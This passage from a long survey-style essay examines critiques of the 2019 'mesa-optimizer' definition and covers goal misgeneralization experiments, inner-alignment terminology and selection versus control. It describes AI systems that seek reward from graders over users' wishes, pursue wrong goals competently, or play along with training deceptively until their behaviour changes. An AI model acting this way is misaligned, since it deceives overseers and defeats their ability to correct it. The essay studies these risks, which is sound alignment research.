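Hubinger and colleagues also admit that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into tasks at different levels. For example, a set of mazes might share a general layout but differ in every detail. The formula identifies x with search, and excludes a shared heuristic such as wall-following, only because it assumes that each task needs a completely distinct policy.

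The same forum reader pointed out that even when each task is new, search generalizes well only if the model can work out what its options are, what each would lead to and how good that outcome would be. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, had the rules of each game built in, so its tree search could calculate the result of any move exactly. The breadth-first search in the three-junction maze likewise had a map. A network that has to learn the consequences of its actions may learn them badly, and its search will then select actions based on wrong predictions.

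### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that the bias toward simplicity can be a reason to expect search, even when training involves little variety. They describe a mesa-optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out.

A maze with 20 junctions and two openings at each has 2²⁰ possible routes, or about a million. For a set of such mazes, one for each correct route, a table of the answers would need 20 bits per maze, or about 21 million bits in all. A search program that solves them all might take 3,000 bits. The saving depends on the task having structure. As the paper points out, a classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress. Chess has a vast number of positions, but the same strategy of looking ahead with the help of heuristics works in all of them.

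The paper suggests that predicting people might also lead to search. People often choose by comparing options, so a model may need a mechanism for comparing options to predict them well, and it could then use that mechanism to make its own choices. The argument is speculative, but it applies to models that learn from human writing, even if they never receive a reward.

Searching takes time. If no wrong route in the 20-junction maze ends early, a breadth-first search may have to score about two million partial and complete routes before it finds the exit, whereas the table needs a single lookup. Because of this, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a "speculative conjecture" that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) can't be a mesa-optimizer if it solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or the shortest possible chain of gates. They expected search to be less of a disadvantage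 in models that can save intermediate results and return to them, since these models don't have to finish the whole computation in one go.

Researchers soon found reasons to doubt that penalties on running time would exclude dangerous optimizers. According to Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had proposed cases in which even minimal circuits could be a problem. Demski also argued more generally that a lookup table is fast but makes an enormous circuit, because it needs an entry for every possible input. Clever algorithms exist largely to avoid that growth, so we should expect the smallest circuit for a hard problem to contain one.

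Demski then considered adding the two penalties, so that doubling the running time raises the total as much as one more bit of length does. The total is then about 3,021 bits for the 3,000-bit search program, even if it takes two million steps, and still about 21 million for the table. Harsher penalties on time are possible, but Demski observed that a human brain has roughly the same processing power available for each thing it does, so its total computation grows only in step with its output. A penalty aimed at computations that grow faster than that would not affect humanlike intelligence.

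### Does gradient descent favor short programs?

The strongest criticism of the compression argument is Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Vendrov used "search" to mean a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. He argued that people expect training to find such processes because they confuse gradient descent with human programming.

A programmer's time costs more than a computer's, so programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a task is often a search with a simple objective. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, probably the shortest sorting program, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. For ten different items, it needs 3,628,800 shuffles on average.

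Training a network is a different problem, which Vendrov described as choosing the weights for a computation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The network has to give the best approximate answer it can within those limits. Any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better policy directly. Gradient descent would have to favor short descriptions very strongly to make up for this loss, and Vendrov doubted that it favors them much at all. He thought networks were more likely to be simple in another sense, roughly that they compute smooth functions, which need not have short programs.

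Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, it generally seems better for training to do most of the optimizing and produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. Vendrov mainly objects to the idea that simplicity will overcome this tendency.

His premise about a fixed number of steps also applies less well now, because it describes a single pass through a network. Language models now commonly write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each pass can use what earlier passes wrote, so the number of sequential steps can be thousands of times larger. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of stored intermediate result to favor mesa-optimization. This doesn't show that such models search, but we can no longer assume that they have too few steps to do so.

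Vendrov allowed that training might still produce search on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where a network can't save computation by taking shortcuts. A comment on the forum version of the 2019 paper proposed a more extreme example. Two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic function scrambles the string into a new one. One player wins if, after ten turns, the string written in binary starts with a 1. The only way to choose well seems to be to try out the possible continuations. The reader who had argued that heuristics could reach any level of performance accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't define them.

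Vendrov also thought that human evolution was a poor guide to neural networks. Genes have to specify a brain in far less information than the brain's connections contain, which forces evolution to find compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same observation about what they called an "information funnel", which supports Vendrov's objection to their own analogy with evolution.

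John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom Vendrov had quoted as a supporter of the compression argument, replied in the comments that he meant something different by search. For him, a search process takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that does well on it. Enumerating candidates is one method, which he called brute force and "wildly inefficient". Better methods use general-purpose tricks, such as saving the answers to subproblems or solving an easier version of a problem as a rough guide to the harder one. People working on difficult problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and look directly at few complete solutions. Wentworth later added that useful heuristics are often general-purpose too, and that search is recursive, since solving a problem involves solving smaller ones.

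Vendrov accepted that human problem-solving works like this but said he wouldn't call it very search-like. His example was Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations, which calculates the answer without evaluating alternatives. To avoid confusion, he switched to the term "selection", which Demski had already used for evaluating many options before choosing one.

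Wentworth's reply weakens Vendrov's argument about computation, because a general problem-solver that rarely enumerates anything need not use much of it. But the reply defends a different kind of search from the one in the 2019 definition. A maze program that compares routes to one fixed exit is an optimizer under the 2019 definition, but it isn't a search process in Wentworth's sense because it can't take in a different problem. A method that goes straight to the best answer for any objective would meet Wentworth's definition, though it's doubtful whether it searches through a space of options. If the compression argument works best for general problem-solving, it gives less support to a definition that requires looking through candidates.

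### Arguments for search as illustrations

Demski thought that disputes like this one missed the main problem. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he called the 2019 paper's arguments "merely illustrative". They made it plausible that training could produce mesa-optimizers. But he had met researchers who treated them as the entire case for concern and concluded that there was nothing to worry about wherever one of their assumptions failed. One believed that the problem could arise for animals selected for reproduction or networks trained to pursue reward, but not for a network like GPT that only learns to predict text.

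Demski preferred an argument with fewer assumptions. If the space of possible models is rich enough, it contains harmful mesa-optimizers, even if they are only a tiny fraction. Powerful training narrows the space to the few models that score very well, and some of the harmful mesa-optimizers will be among them. Training could therefore produce one, and nobody knows how to show that the chance is small. Demski saw the lack of such a proof as the core of the inner alignment problem.

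Demski considered it "exactly wrong", as a claim anyone could rely on, that a mesa-optimizer must be more complicated than a model that simply does the task because it needs a goal and a planning algorithm as well as knowledge of the world. If the world that a model has to predict contains people with goals and plans, the model must already represent such things, and using them itself may take very little extra complexity. The 2019 paper made a similar suggestion about predicting people, but Demski used the idea for a weaker conclusion, that nobody can rule out on grounds of simplicity that prediction leads to search.

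On this view, the safety problem remains even if Vendrov is right about the usual effect of gradient descent. That is reasonable for someone who wants a guarantee. It is less helpful for Hubinger's question about how likely training is to produce an optimizer, since "some chance" covers both one in ten and one in a billion. The arguments about variety and compression were attempts to gauge the size of that chance, so objections to them matter.

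Demski's position also gives some reason to question the decision to define optimizers by their internals. For a proof, he wanted a definition that covered every dangerous system, even if it covered some harmless ones too. One of his candidates was ordinary generalization accuracy. A strong enough guarantee that a model will keep performing well in new situations would rule out competent pursuit of the wrong goal, whatever the mechanism, so the proof would not need the 2019 definition. But nobody had such a guarantee, and Demski's other candidates included internal properties, such as whether a model represents goals explicitly or does a lot of inference while in use.

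### Varied training without search

More recently, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model tries to work out what will score well and does that, whatever the task.

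The resemblance to the 2019 model is close. Suppose training consists of 10,000 rounds, spread evenly over N environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 10,000/N rounds, which is 1,000 rounds if there are 10 environments and 10 rounds if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 rounds, however many environments there are. As in the formula with P and N, only what is specific to one task gets a smaller share as the number of tasks grows.

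*Physics of RL* (2026) gives rough numbers for this effect, using a toy model of the same question. It compares reward-seeking reasoning with behavior that earns high reward without any thought of reward. The less likely the model is to reason about reward at the start of training, the more varied the training must be for that reasoning to dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

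None of this requires search in the 2019 sense. A model could seek reward by comparing the predicted scores of several possible answers. It could also follow a single learned rule, such as "do what the grading instructions emphasize", without considering alternatives. Both strategies carry over to new environments, and if training rewarded them equally, the rewards would not favor the first. The newer arguments therefore give reason to expect that varied training produces general strategies, but they leave open whether those strategies involve search.

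*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. The equation comes from evolutionary biology and relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. One experiment used a tabular policy, which can never be a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out. It trained the policy on actions of varying quality, with the same reward function throughout, and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how closely it correlated with quality. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively, as the equation predicts.

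## The objection that it leaves out humans and rule-following agents

Humans are the standard example of mesa-optimizers, and the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues treats natural selection as their base optimizer. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI alignment, objected in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that humans are "clearly not mesa optimizers" under the paper's own definition, because most of the optimizing they do is implicit. He also argued that a simple network that only follows a rule can fail in the way the paper warns about. If he was right on both points, the definition excludes the standard example and some of the systems that can fail in this way.

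### How much people search

Barnett had ordinary behavior in mind, such as walking around, looking for food, talking to people and doing a job. He suspected that a brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most before acting, and that the heuristics that produce those few contribute most of the optimization. By Yudkowsky's measure, if a person could do any of 1,024 things at a given moment, heuristics that narrowed these to four would contribute 8 bits of optimization power, and choosing the best of the four would contribute only 2. Barnett also saw little reason to think that the final choice involves scoring the alternatives against an explicit objective.

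Barnett gave two possible grounds for calling something an optimizer. An observer may know that it runs a search, or may know so little about it that assuming a goal is the best way to predict it, which is Dennett's intentional stance. He thought that people qualify only on the second ground, and that better models of the brain would replace the description of people as optimizers.

Wei Dai, whose 2003 message had anticipated the idea of mesa-optimization, disagreed in the comments. Dai wrote that the 9/11 attackers had surely searched through possible plans for ones that served an objective, and asked whether Barnett could name highly dangerous people who hadn't. Another commenter gave the example of people trying to get out of debt. Barnett agreed that someone who lists possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest is optimizing explicitly, and that terrorist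 organizations may deliberate in a similar way. But he thought that very little human behavior is like this.

Dai also asked what the word "explicit" was supposed to exclude, since a person's criterion for choosing presumably lies in the connections between neurons. Barnett answered that information is explicit if somebody could extract it easily, and predicted that extracting any consistent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. This definition of "explicit" is stricter than anything in the 2019 paper. Under it, whether a system counts as an optimizer would also depend partly on the skill of the people examining it.

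In an exchange collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, two of the paper's authors treated humans as an unusual case. Hubinger said that he reserved "mesa-optimizer" for systems that mechanistically implement search, and that humans probably count but are "fairly non-central". Mikulik told a reader that humans are "fairly weird" because evolution selected them for an objective that AI developers are unlikely to use. He expected the way AI systems represent objectives to depend on how the field progressed. If progress came mainly from larger models and more computation, AI systems would probably represent objectives much as humans do. If it came from designs with separate components for perception, planning and evaluation, the objectives would be more explicit. Mikulik tentatively thought that the modular designs would be safer, but that the simpler designs would perform better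 with enough computation. Large language models are mostly stacks of similar layers, so on his view their objectives, if they have any, should be about as explicit as a person's.

The definition's wording partly supports Hubinger, because it requires a system to search but sets no minimum frequency. A person who compares ways of paying off a debt once a year therefore meets the search requirement. The requirement about the objective fits people less well. The same person may compare repayment plans by total interest and restaurants by price and distance. Each search has a criterion, but the definition seems to describe a single objective function, and nobody has found one in the brain that covers both.

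### Three prisoners

The commenter who had brought up debt then used an example to show why occasional planning matters. An architect is designing a prison for three people. Alice is obsessed with escaping, and she eats, sleeps and makes friends only to the extent that it helps her get out. Carol reads, works and socializes. She would walk through an open door, but she never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends about thirty minutes, at scattered moments, watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another thirty before sleeping thinking hard about how to break out.

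Bob's psychology is much closer to Carol's, since they spend 96 percent of the day on the same things for the same reasons. But suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90 percent reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once, a chance of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That figure assumes the layers fail independently, and Bob's planning undermines the assumption because he is looking for a situation in which all five fail together. Alice would find one sooner, but the commenter regarded that as a difference of degree. On this view, what matters is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behavior.

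The example is a good answer to Barnett's point that people rarely search, but it does less to show that a system like Bob has an objective somebody could find. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later worked at Google DeepMind, replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition, but the choice of solution often does. People who accept the 2019 definition might develop tools to find the mesa-objective in a network's weights and check it. Shah didn't think this would work for Bob.

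### Chests and keys

Barnett's example of a rule-following agent came from a game he had proposed earlier in 2019 to demonstrate misaligned mesa-optimization. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It earns reward by opening chests, and opening a chest uses up one key. If the training mazes have many chests and few keys, such as eight chests and two keys, an agent that always goes for the nearest key will do well, because it needs every key it can get. In a maze with eight keys and two chests, six of the keys are useless, but an agent that had learned to pursue keys might collect them all anyway.

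An agent can appear to pursue a goal without searching through plans. Barnett described a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once and in one direction, that had learned a simple rule: move toward a key if one is in sight, and otherwise move along the wall. The only selection occurs at the end, when the network takes the action with the highest output. Someone watching would probably assume the agent was searching for ways to get more keys. Barnett called this a good model of the agent but thought the rule was a better one.

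Mikulik had praised the game when Barnett first proposed it, but warned that an inner alignment failure in it would not automatically involve a mesa-optimizer. He thought there was room for philosophical disagreement if the agent's policy was very simple. Shah asked why it mattered whether the agent was "internally performing some kind of search", since the danger comes from capabilities that generalize when the objective doesn't. To avoid the issue, Barnett suggested a test in which researchers write one program that collects keys as well as possible and another that opens chests as well as possible, then see which one the trained agent resembles.

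Even the final step, taking the highest output, is harder to classify than Barnett implied. In a separate discussion, Mikulik considered the DQN, whose Q-values are predictions of future reward. If training goes well, a DQN compares actions using values that literally represent its objective. Mikulik thought this might be rudimentary optimization, but said he was "quite confused" about how to classify the DQN. Other training methods adjust a network's outputs until the resulting behavior scores well, and those outputs needn't predict anything. Two agents could therefore chase keys in the same way, each picking the largest of four numbers, even though only one was comparing estimates of reward.

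### The lunar lander

Dai had also asked for a realistic case in which a system without mesa-optimization goes badly wrong. Barnett admitted that he hadn't supplied one and said there was about a 50 percent chance he would write a post with detailed examples. He published that post in January 2020.

The agent in this post works like a switch. It checks which of several states the world is in, runs the sequence of actions assigned to that state, and repeats. Barnett illustrated this with a standard reinforcement-learning game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. He supposed that the pad is always red during training, although what really identifies it is a pair of flags, one on each side. The agent might then learn three rules:

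- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right one at 50 percent.
- If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50 percent and the right one at 45 percent.
- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35 percent.

Given a blue pad and a red crater, the agent steers competently into the crater.

Barnett pointed out that the agent had located the red ground correctly, and that one could say it had a different goal from ours just as well as say it was mistaken about where the pad is. He regarded both descriptions as models that help people interpret the behavior. Calling the behavior a mistake can mislead, because it suggests that the agent would correct itself if it learned more about the world. None of the three rules mentions flags, so learning about flags would not change its behavior.

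A lander with three rules is too simple to be dangerous, so Barnett imagined an agent with the same overall structure that could call on very powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems and one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines would run searches, so the agent could be as capable as one that searched all the time. But Barnett argued that the misalignment would come from the switch, which runs the wrong subroutine when it misclassifies the situation, and not from the objective of any search.

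Hubinger replied that this was still optimization, with a switch determining the objective. An objective can be piecewise, with different parts for different circumstances. He didn't expect that to make a network much harder to interpret, because a switch is simple and the search would still do most of the difficult computation. Barnett answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but it would be more natural just to state the instructions. With enough such clauses, even a calculator could be described as maximizing the probability of displaying whatever its source code makes it display.

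The two seem to be right about different agents. The lander with three rules doesn't compare options, so a piecewise objective would have nothing to score, and the lander isn't an optimizer in the 2019 sense. Hubinger's reply works better for an agent that searches. For example, a planner might score routes by how close they end to a pair of coordinates, while a switch fills in the coordinates of the nearest red patch. Someone who inspected only the planner would find nothing wrong with it. But in the 2019 paper, an objective can point to information held elsewhere in the model, such as these coordinates, so the switch helps determine the mesa-objective.

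Hubinger still believed, with considerable uncertainty, that a system needs optimization for its capabilities to be robust enough to pose serious risk. He was more concerned about agents whose objectives and optimization change each other in a feedback loop, as seems to happen in humans. Someone interpreting such an agent couldn't extract a fixed list of cases from it, because its search would keep changing the list. Shah agreed with Barnett that powerful agents might follow heuristics, but noted in his newsletter that people with other intuitions had not found the post convincing.

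A commenter on the post raised the borderline case of ants, which sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die. A colony carries out a kind of search through the behavior of many ants, whether or not any single ant searches. The circling is hard to predict from the rules each ant follows, but it requires no search inside the ant.

### Shah's three levels and Mikulik's two claims

Shah, replying to Barnett's first post, described three levels of worry. The most general is that a trained system behaves badly in new situations, in any way at all. The middle one is that it makes sense to call the system goal-directed, and its goal under the intentional stance differs from the base objective. The most specific is that the system contains a search algorithm, a world model and a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that are all explicit. A maze robot that spins in place when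 the doors turn blue fits only the most general level. Barnett's key-collecting network fits the middle level, and a robot that runs a breadth-first search for red objects comes close to the most specific.

Shah was worried about the middle level. He thought most people who read the 2019 paper started to worry about the most specific level instead, and he wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the middle one. In a newsletter summary of Barnett's post, Shah said it was very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers as the paper defined them. He also disclosed that Barnett had written the post right after a conversation with him, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent evidence.

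Although Mikulik was one of the paper's four equal contributors, he mostly agreed with Shah. He separated two claims. "Optimisers" is the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and he was happy to drop it. "Mesa≠Base" is the claim that, whatever the right description of agents is, their own goals generally differ from the reward. Mikulik regarded this as the main claim of mesa-optimization and wanted to keep it. It can be true of humans even if they rarely search, because it requires only that what a system pursues differs from the criterion that selected it. He admitted that by "mesa-optimiser" he usually meant Shah's middle level, and that "strictly that's sinful" because the paper's definition requires search.

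Hubinger still thought that all the models he was most worried about search internally in a meaningful sense, "at least to the same extent that humans do". He also called this one of the major open questions about inner alignment. Within a year, two of the paper's authors disagreed about whether its central definition was essential to its argument.

### "Malign generalization"

Barnett proposed talking about "malign generalization" instead. This happens when a system trained on one objective does something in use that is so bad that the people who trained it would have preferred it to fail completely. He credited the term to Hjalmar Wijk. Hubinger pointed out that Wijk had taken it, with a slightly different meaning, from a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

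The term applies to the key-collector, the lander and humans without any claim about how they work. Barnett considered this an advantage while the phenomenon was poorly understood. Researchers who assume that a network has an explicit objective may spend their time on methods for extracting it, and these methods will be of little use if it doesn't exist.

Mikulik agreed that the 2019 paper had assumed too much, and thought in hindsight that its analysis should have covered more causes of malign generalization. But he found the replacement "too limiting" because it doesn't mention goals. A program that sets drug doses might, given a patient heavier than any in its training data, prescribe ten times the safe amount. This would be malign generalization, since a hospital would much rather the program had crashed. But the program isn't pursuing a goal, and it won't find a way around a nurse who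 blocks the dose. Mikulik thought that describing systems as having goals avoided the excess theory involved in describing them as optimizers.

### The dispute over "inner alignment"

Mikulik suggested that "inner alignment" might be the right name for the problem of aligning the mesa-objective with the base objective, whether or not the system searches. Christiano also used the term broadly, for cases where a policy performs well in training but is trying to do something other than what its developers wanted. In the 2019 paper, however, the term applies only to mesa-optimizers.

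In November 2020, Hubinger defended the narrower use in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. He called an agent "capability robust" if it performs well on its behavioral objective even off-distribution, and "objective robust" if the best policy for its behavioral objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. Inner alignment is the same condition as objective robustness, but with the mesa-objective in place of the behavioral one, so it applies only to mesa-optimizers. In these terms, the key-collecting network fails at objective robustness but has no inner alignment problem. Deceptive alignment is an inner alignment problem if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise an objective robustness problem.

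Hubinger held that inner alignment implies objective robustness because a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective "should match its mesa-objective". The 2019 paper's cleaning robot, which cleaned only because its world model was wrong, is hard to reconcile with this step. A reviewer of Hubinger's post raised a different case, in which a well-meaning AI researcher unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher's behavior shows a good objective, so under Hubinger's scheme the fault must be a lack of capability robustness, but the reviewer couldn't see in what sense the researcher lacked it.

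In June 2021, members of a team that had just run experiments on objective robustness published a longer criticism of the behavioral objective. If perfect inverse reinforcement learning treats everything a system does as optimal for some objective, the objective it recovers only restates the policy. No system can then perform badly on its own behavioral objective, so every failure counts as a failure of objective robustness. Measuring capability against the base objective doesn't separate capability failures from objective robustness failures either, because an incapable model's behavioral objective will also differ from the base objective. A procedure that corrected for the system's biases would do better, but somebody would have to decide how to tell a bias from a strange preference.

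The team preferred an approach Shah had suggested, which they called "generalization-focused". It divides the problem into getting good behavior in the training situations and acceptable behavior in all others, without mentioning the model's objective. The team still wanted to distinguish incompetent failures from competent pursuit of the wrong thing, but treated these as the ends of a spectrum.

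A month later, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) took the opposite approach and proposed calling an agent "intent aligned" if the best policy for its mesa-objective would do nothing that humans judge to be bad. Outer and inner alignment together then give intent alignment directly, so objective robustness is no longer needed. The post called this "a bit of a shame" and recommended keeping objective robustness within the generalization-focused approach. Its definition is tidier than Hubinger's for mesa-optimizers, but it does not apply to the lander, which has no mesa-objective.

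### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues first released their paper in 2021 under the heading of objective robustness. By 2022 they had renamed it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the new term remained in use.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. Touching a coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents got past the obstacles as skillfully as before, but they generally carried on to the end of the level and picked up the coin only if they happened to run into it.

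Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, made this failure much less common. They counted levels in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin but reached the end, so that they wouldn't mistake clumsiness for a wrong goal. They also trained agents on a version of Barnett's game with more chests than keys. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

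The paper's formal definition draws on earlier work that compares two ways of predicting a system's behavior, by treating it as an "agent" that acts to achieve some goal or as a "device" that maps inputs to outputs. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behavior there is more probable under the agent description. As an invented example, suppose a system makes ten moves, choosing among four directions each time. The goal "reach the end of the level" gives each move it made a probability of 0.9, or 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for all ten. Even if that goal started with a probability of only one in 1,000, the result is about 0.00035. A device description with no rule for these unfamiliar screens gives each move a probability of 0.25, or about 0.000001 for all ten, so the agent description is much more probable. But "always move right" is also a device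 description, and it might predict the ten moves perfectly, so the result depends on how probable such rules are at the start.

This matters for CoinRun, where the rule "run right and jump over things" would account for much of what the agents did. The team acknowledged that one could say the agents had never learned the skill of pursuing a coin, but found it more natural to say that the agents had learned to navigate levels and had the wrong objective. The team said explicitly that it had not demonstrated mesa-optimization.

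In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and defined it without assuming anything about a model's internal structure. They call a model capable of a task if slight tuning, such as a better prompt or a little more training, would make it do the task well. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view what it does without any tuning as achieving that goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the intended task but behaves consistently with some other goal.

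One of their examples used Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for before answering. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked a needless question, like what 6 was, before working out the answer. It could do the sum, but it behaved as though it also had to ask a question first.

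Shah and colleagues' definition is broad enough to include some very simple systems. If somebody moves the exit of the three-junction maze, a robot following its memorized list of turns still goes to the old exit. One can view this as achieving the goal of reaching the old exit, and changing one or two entries would make the list work in the new maze. It seems odd to say that a list of three turns has the wrong goal, but the definition's wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

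### A behavioral test of reward-seeking

In CoinRun, researchers could separate two possible goals by moving a coin. They have no similarly simple way to test whether a language model is trying to satisfy its grader or to do what its users want, because during training the grader usually rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) separated these goals by changing what the model believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

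Since all the versions came from one run, the trend is good evidence that this training increased the tendency to please the grader. It is also the kind of evidence Barnett had asked for with his two hand-written programs, because the two candidate goals lead to different actions and the researchers can see which action the model takes. However, the experiment tests only goals that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't test for search. A version of o3 that predicted the grader's score for several answers would act to please the grader, and so would one that had learned to do whatever it was told the grader wanted.

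### What a definition without search gives up

Dropping search makes it harder to know when a description in terms of goals will stop working, as Mikulik had argued in defense of the 2019 definition. Treating a system as if it optimizes something is always an approximation. If the system internally uses an evaluation of X to make its decisions, an observer can at least expect the approximation to fail where that evaluation doesn't connect properly with the rest of the system, such as when the system's model of the world is wrong. If the system only looks as though it optimizes for X, the observer doesn't know why the description has worked so far.

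Two robots could both head for red objects, one by planning routes on a map and the other by turning toward any red it sees. In an open room, both would go straight to the target, and "it seeks red things" would predict their behavior equally well. If a glass wall with a gap at the far end blocked the way, the planner would go around it and the other robot would drive into it. Both would have goal misgeneralization if their developers wanted them to seek doors, but keeping the planner away from something red would take far more care.

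A purely behavioral definition also leaves out a model's internals, and Hubinger argued on AXRP that estimating how likely training is to produce a model requires knowing something about them. Leaving them out also removes a possible route to a solution. Hubinger hoped that if dangerous models do search, researchers could separate them into parts, through their design or with tools for examining networks, and then check the part that contains the objective. Barnett and Shah would answer that such a part may not exist. Neither side could settle that by choosing a definition, because it is a question about trained networks.

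The loss is most serious for deception. Mikulik observed that the behavioral objective of maximizing paperclips is "totally consistent with playing along with the base objective for a while". A model that did this would behave the same throughout training as one that had learned the intended goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would show goal misgeneralization only once its behavior changed, and by then it might be too late to correct it.

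## The objection that it leaves out systems that steer without searching

A heat-seeking missile can follow a moving target by applying a formula to what its sensors detect. If it never compares alternative courses, it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition, however reliably it hits its target. Abram Demski questioned this exclusion in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the forum version of "Risks from Learned Optimization". He argued that people use "optimizer" for two different things. Selection means generating and evaluating many options before settling on one, and control means steering along the single course of events that actually happens. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had restricted itself to selection.

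### Selection and control

A program that tunes a neural network is a typical selection process. It can construct a setting of the weights, measure how good that setting is, and try another. A bad attempt wastes time but doesn't make later attempts worse, and only the final setting matters. The simplest selection process is a filter, which accepts or rejects things in a single pass, and natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the filtering.

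A missile flies only once. Its sensors supply partial information on the way, but only the path it takes produces a full result. Every fin movement matters because it affects both how close the missile will come to the target and which courses remain possible.

Whether a system searches matters for Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which compares a result with a random pick. If a program scores 1,024 routes and returns the only good one, an observer can count the routes, read the scores, and calculate that the program exerted 10 bits of optimization power. For a guided missile, the observer has to decide what would have happened without the guidance. Suppose the missile always hits, but would hit once in 1,024 launches if its fins moved randomly and once in eight if it flew straight. The guidance then contributes 10 bits compared with random fin movement and 3 bits compared with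 straight flight. The missile also needn't contain any score for outcomes, so the observer may have to infer what it is aiming at.

Demski looked for a single feature that separates selection from control and found exceptions to every candidate. Good feedback doesn't separate them, since gradient descent works with noisy estimates and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another candidate was whether earlier choices affect later ones. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, and no choice changes what the machines will pay. Demski still called this a control problem because the player keeps every win and loss. He preferred to say that in selection only the end result matters, while in control every result along the way does. But natural selection, one of his examples of selection, doesn't fit that description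 well. A commenter doubted that natural selection was a good example, because earlier organisms make up much of the environment where later ones compete.

By the end of the essay, Demski suspected that selection and control might be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. One can look inside the system for options and scores, or watch from outside how well it does with its one chance to act. A co-author of the 2019 paper agreed in the comments and said this loosely matched the paper's distinction between the mesa-objective and the behavioral objective.

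### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski arranged five things in a series to ask at what point a powerful controller becomes an agent.

| System | Sensing and acting | Target represented inside? | Compares options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | None to speak of | No | No |
| Thermostat | Measures temperature, switches heating | Yes, the set temperature | No |
| Plant | Many sensors and responses | Apparently not | No |
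| Guided missile | Tracks a target and steers, perhaps with a simple model of the world | Yes, within its model | Probably not |
| Chess program | Reads the board and moves | Yes | Yes |

The 2019 definition draws its line just before the chess program, and the requirement to search is what puts the line there. An ordinary thermostat already represents its objective explicitly. So does the missile, which on Demski's account even reasons about how to achieve that objective, but by explicit formulas. (He wasn't sure how real missiles work.)

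Demski thought things become "agent-like" somewhere earlier in the series. Plants have no apparent target inside them, yet they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. He suggested that somebody might invent a measure of "control power" that scores bottle caps very low and systems with elaborate feedback loops high, whether or not they search. He also thought a controller could optimize powerfully for the wrong thing and cause severe harm, though not by explicitly planning to betray its developers. He added that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

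One of the 2019 paper's authors replied with two reasons for basing the definition on selection rather than control. First, a selector given a very different input will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, "because that's how selectors work", whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument. Second, any agent trained by reinforcement learning has to act step by step in an environment, so it is always in the position of a controller, and a definition based on control would make it hard to say which agents are not optimizers. The author still wanted a purely behavioral distinction, because behavior causes the harm, but said the paper's authors hadn't been able to find one.

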